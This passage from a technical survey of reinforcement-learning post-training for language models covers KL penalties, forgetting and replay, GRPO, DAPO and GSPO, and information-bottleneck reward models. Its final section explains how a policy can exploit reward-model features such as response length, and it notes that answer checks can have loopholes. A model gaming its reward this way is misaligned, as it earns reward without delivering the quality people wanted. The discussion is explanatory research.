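A planning experiment comes closer to the tests on held-out levels. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. The model first had supervised training on routes between about 20% of the connected pairs of points, then reinforcement learning on a new selection of pairs. This allowed a comparison of three groups: pairs introduced during reinforcement learning, pairs used only in supervised training, and pairs the model had never trained on.

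Without a KL penalty, the model learned the new pairs well but gradually forgot old ones. Strong penalties prevented it from learning the new pairs and limited its improvement on pairs it had never seen. A penalty weight of 0.0001 gave the best balance. The unseen pairs come from the same network as the training pairs, so this is evidence about held-out problems. The model is also far smaller than any in practical use.

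Wang and colleagues also derived the policy at which training settles. For every next point that keeps a nonzero probability,

π(next point) ∝ π_ref(next point) exp(p/β)

where p is the probability that the current model will complete a valid route after that choice. This formula suggests why a modest penalty can block learning. Suppose the model completes one route in 1,000 after the correct first step and none after a wrong one. At β = 0.01, the correct step gains a factor of only e^0.1, or 1.1. At β = 0.0001 it gains e^10, or about 22,000. The model has little reason to prefer the correct first step until it has learned the later ones. (The printed training loss gives the penalty the wrong sign, but the derivation of this formula uses the right one.)

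The penalty also kept the model's routes varied. Without it, the model eventually found a valid route for every training pair but produced only one for each. Once every sampled route earns the same reward, each update makes the sampled route more likely. These changes cancel on average, but random fluctuations accumulate until a single route remains. Continued training then lowered accuracy on unseen pairs. The penalty counteracts the drift by pulling the policy back towards the reference model's mixture of routes. GRPO avoids this particular drift because it makes no reward-based update when every response in a group is correct.

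A model trained with GRPO can still lose the ability to solve problems it once solved. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during training and compared the model's success rate on each with its best rate so far. Qwen3-8B-Base started at 23.7% on held-out mathematics problems and reached 34.4% with GRPO. This net gain of 10.7 points consisted of 28.2 points of improvement minus 17.5 points of later losses, which occurred while the model was still training on problems of the same kind.

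One cause is that a model learns only from what it currently produces. If it stops finding the solution to a problem, none of its responses to that problem earns a reward, and it has nothing from which to relearn the solution. Shen and colleagues therefore stored correct responses and continued to train the model on them, a technique called replay:

| Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics | Success with one response | At least one success in 64 |
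|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.7% | 77.3% |
| GRPO | 34.4% | 68.8% |
| GRPO with replay | 41.3% | 75.5% |

They then compared replay with KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, models trained with either penalty learned less and still forgot more than they did with replay. Neither penalty matched replay's success rate with one response or with 64. On programming, models trained with the stronger penalty could still solve nearly all the problems that the original model could solve in 64 attempts, but they improved much less. The penalty also did not consistently prevent training from collapsing at high learning rates, while training with replay remained stable.

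Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method protects. The KL penalty pulls the model towards its original behaviour, including its mistakes, and does not protect solutions discovered later. Replay protects only successes, whenever the model found them. The original model had more worth preserving on the programming problems, most of which it could already solve in 64 attempts.

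### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Several methods for training models to reason omit the KL penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *DAPO*, arguing that a model moves far from its starting point anyway as it learns to write long chains of reasoning. Luo and colleagues report that GSPO also removes it to allow more learning.

The rewards have also changed. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a piece of code, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. These checks can still have loopholes, but staying near the reference model is a less obvious way to address them. The penalty also takes time to compute. Kumar and colleagues found that, compared with GSPO, each training step was 37% slower for GRPO with a penalty and 11% slower for CFA.

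Later results support part of this decision. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually did not affect forgetting, and the planning experiment shows how a penalty can keep a model from learning unfamiliar problems. But training without protection can destroy useful abilities, as the losses on medical images and mathematics show. Some developers keep the penalty and periodically replace the reference model with a more recent version. This lets the model move further from the original, and the newer reference can preserve solutions that the original lacked.

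### Bottlenecks in reasoning and reward models

Some methods apply an information bottleneck more directly. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (Lei, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats a chain of reasoning as a code between the prompt and the answer. Good reasoning should contain a lot of information about the correct answer and little that is specific to the prompt. The paper's method, IB-aware reasoning optimisation, approximates this goal by adjusting the entropy bonus for each token to encourage randomness where the advantage is positive and discourage it where the advantage is negative.

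This limits information only loosely. Making the reasoning more random for a given prompt reduces its information about the prompt only if the variety of reasoning across all prompts does not rise by as much. A KL penalty with a prior that does not depend on the prompt would give a true upper bound on this information, but it would also penalise the model for mentioning the numbers it needs to solve the problem.

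Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead put the bottleneck in the reward model. Their method, *InfoRM*, encodes a prompt and response as a noisy code, penalises the code's divergence from a prior, and computes the reward from the code. This is meant to discard features unrelated to human preferences, so that the policy cannot exploit them.

Generalisation under distribution shift matters a great deal here because the policy, as it learns, produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A bottleneck should help the reward model ignore details that were irrelevant to people's choices in that data. It offers less protection against a feature such as length if people mostly chose the longer response. Length then predicts their choices and takes few bits to encode, so the reward model can keep it under a strong penalty and discard subtler signs of quality. The policy could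 then earn more reward by writing longer responses, even when the extra length is no longer useful.
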